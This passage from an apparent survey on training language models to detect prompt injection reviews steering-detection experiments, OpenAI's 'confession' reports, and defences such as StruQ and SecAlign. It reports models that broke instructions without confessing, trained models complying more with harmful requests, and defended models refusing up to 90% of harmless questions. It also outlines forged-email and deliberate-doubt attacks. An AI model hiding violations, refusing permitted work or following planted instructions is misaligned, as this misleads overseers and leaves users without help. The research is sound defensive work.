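| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

None of the trained models reported an injection on clean inputs in the main test. Training can therefore turn an internal disturbance into a fairly reliable verbal report. But training also made every model in the table easier to push towards a wrong answer. This is partly because strong interference often made the original models produce garbled text, which did not count as the attacker's answer, while the trained models stayed coherent and gave that answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that the internal signal behind the report did not counteract the interference.

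The training also made the models worse in other ways. Gemma's score on the GSM8K math word problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the same adjustment kept full detection on Gemma, with a GSM8K score of 33.2%. Without any interference, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%.

Gemma was also better at detecting new patterns that resembled those in training. When the researchers built patterns by other methods, Gemma detected at least 64% of those that pointed in a similar direction to the training patterns and at most 9% of those that did not. It had learned to recognise one family of disturbances rather than interference in general. An assistant that faces attacks by email would need training examples built from planted text.

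A model trained to report that it detects something may have learned only to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a stronger pattern into small models made them more inclined to answer yes in general, but no better at detecting the injection. In *Steering Awareness*, the clean and random controls count against this explanation, since Gemma correctly rejected 94% of the random patterns. But when the researchers trained Gemma on patterns injected at an early layer, it reported an injection every time, including on clean inputs.

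OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a larger model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, trained to write a report on its own conduct after its answer, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate program rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting wrongdoing never lowers the reward for the main answer.

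In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. This is the chance of both events together, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must have been higher. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, its confession became much more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective.

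Most missed confessions occurred when the model had not detected its mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions against tampering, because an assistant that accepts a forged notice as genuine has detected nothing to report. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions included in its confession format. A developer could add a question about suspicious text in the input, so that the confession also serves as a tampering report.

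Answering that question would require a different kind of reward. OpenAI's reward program can check an admission of misconduct without being given the truth beforehand, because the model can cite the evidence in its own answer. It could similarly check a claim that an email contains an order to the assistant. It could not confirm that a supplier's notice is forged, so the developer would have to train on forgeries that are already labeled.

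### Learned shortcuts and needless doubt

A model trained on attacks may learn what attacks usually look like instead of what makes them harmful. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to resist injected instructions. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and measured how often the model refused each.

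| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The likely cause is that attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt. There is weaker evidence for a second shortcut, relying on words that often appear in attacks. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 9% of ordinary safe prompts and 59% of safe prompts containing such words. But it still flagged 48% of the second group after the words were removed, so something else about those prompts caused most of the alarms. Removing the words had a larger effect on another filter, ProtectAI v2, cutting its false alarms from 54% to 24%.

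The paper also claims that the defences fail on unfamiliar topics. But most of the accuracy figures behind this claim match the averages from the two-question prompts, so they cannot separate the effect of topic from the effect of position.

A model trained to report its confidence could learn the same shortcuts, and might state 30% confidence merely because a question came last. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data, but leave open how much this would weaken protection. Matched negatives served a similar purpose in the probe experiments and reduced false alarms, but mostly on the kinds of look-alike that appeared in training.

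A detector that raises few false alarms on familiar text can raise many on other text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran trained injection detectors on harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30% of tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in a second simulator. An agent that stopped at every alarm would have abandoned 69% of its AgentDojo tasks. Other detectors flagged almost nothing in either simulator, so a high false-alarm rate is avoidable, but a detector can also keep its rate low by rarely flagging anything.

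RLCR's reward gives some protection against needless doubt because it penalises it as heavily as misplaced certainty. A model that states 20% confidence on a clean mailbox where it is right 90% of the time gets 0.49 less reward on average than if it had stated 90%. But the penalty applies only to inputs seen in training. If a developer's training set had emails but no payment records, the assistant could end up stating low confidence on every payment record.

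### New attacks and deliberate doubt

Training seems to carry over to attacks that disturb a model in much the same way as those it trained on. The image classifiers handled several new kinds of pixel change, and Gemma detected patterns close to those in its training. Attacks with a different effect succeeded, as the requests for hidden instructions did against DataSentinel. A developer can estimate this weakness by keeping whole types of attack out of the training set and testing on them. This would not measure how well the model resists an attacker who searches for whatever the training missed, and Tramèr's theorem suggests that there is no easy way to stop such an attacker when the edits are small.

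If training succeeds in making signs of tampering reliably lower an assistant's confidence, anyone can also add those signs to a genuine email thread to make the assistant doubt a correct answer. Obadinma and Zhu had already deliberately lowered stated confidence in models without such training. Better calibration may also help attackers, since *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* notes that accurate confidence scores can expose patterns useful for targeted attacks. A company can reduce that risk by hiding the scores from outsiders.

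A separate report would limit the damage a fraudster could do by deliberately raising doubt, if it identified the suspicious passage. The company's software could remove the passage, ask the model the question again and compare the two answers. If the fraudster had only added a conspicuous fake order to a genuine thread, the answer would stay the same and the employee could pay. If the passage said that the supplier had changed banks, the model would give the old account once it was removed. That answer would be wrong if the notice was genuine, so the employee would still have to phone the supplier.
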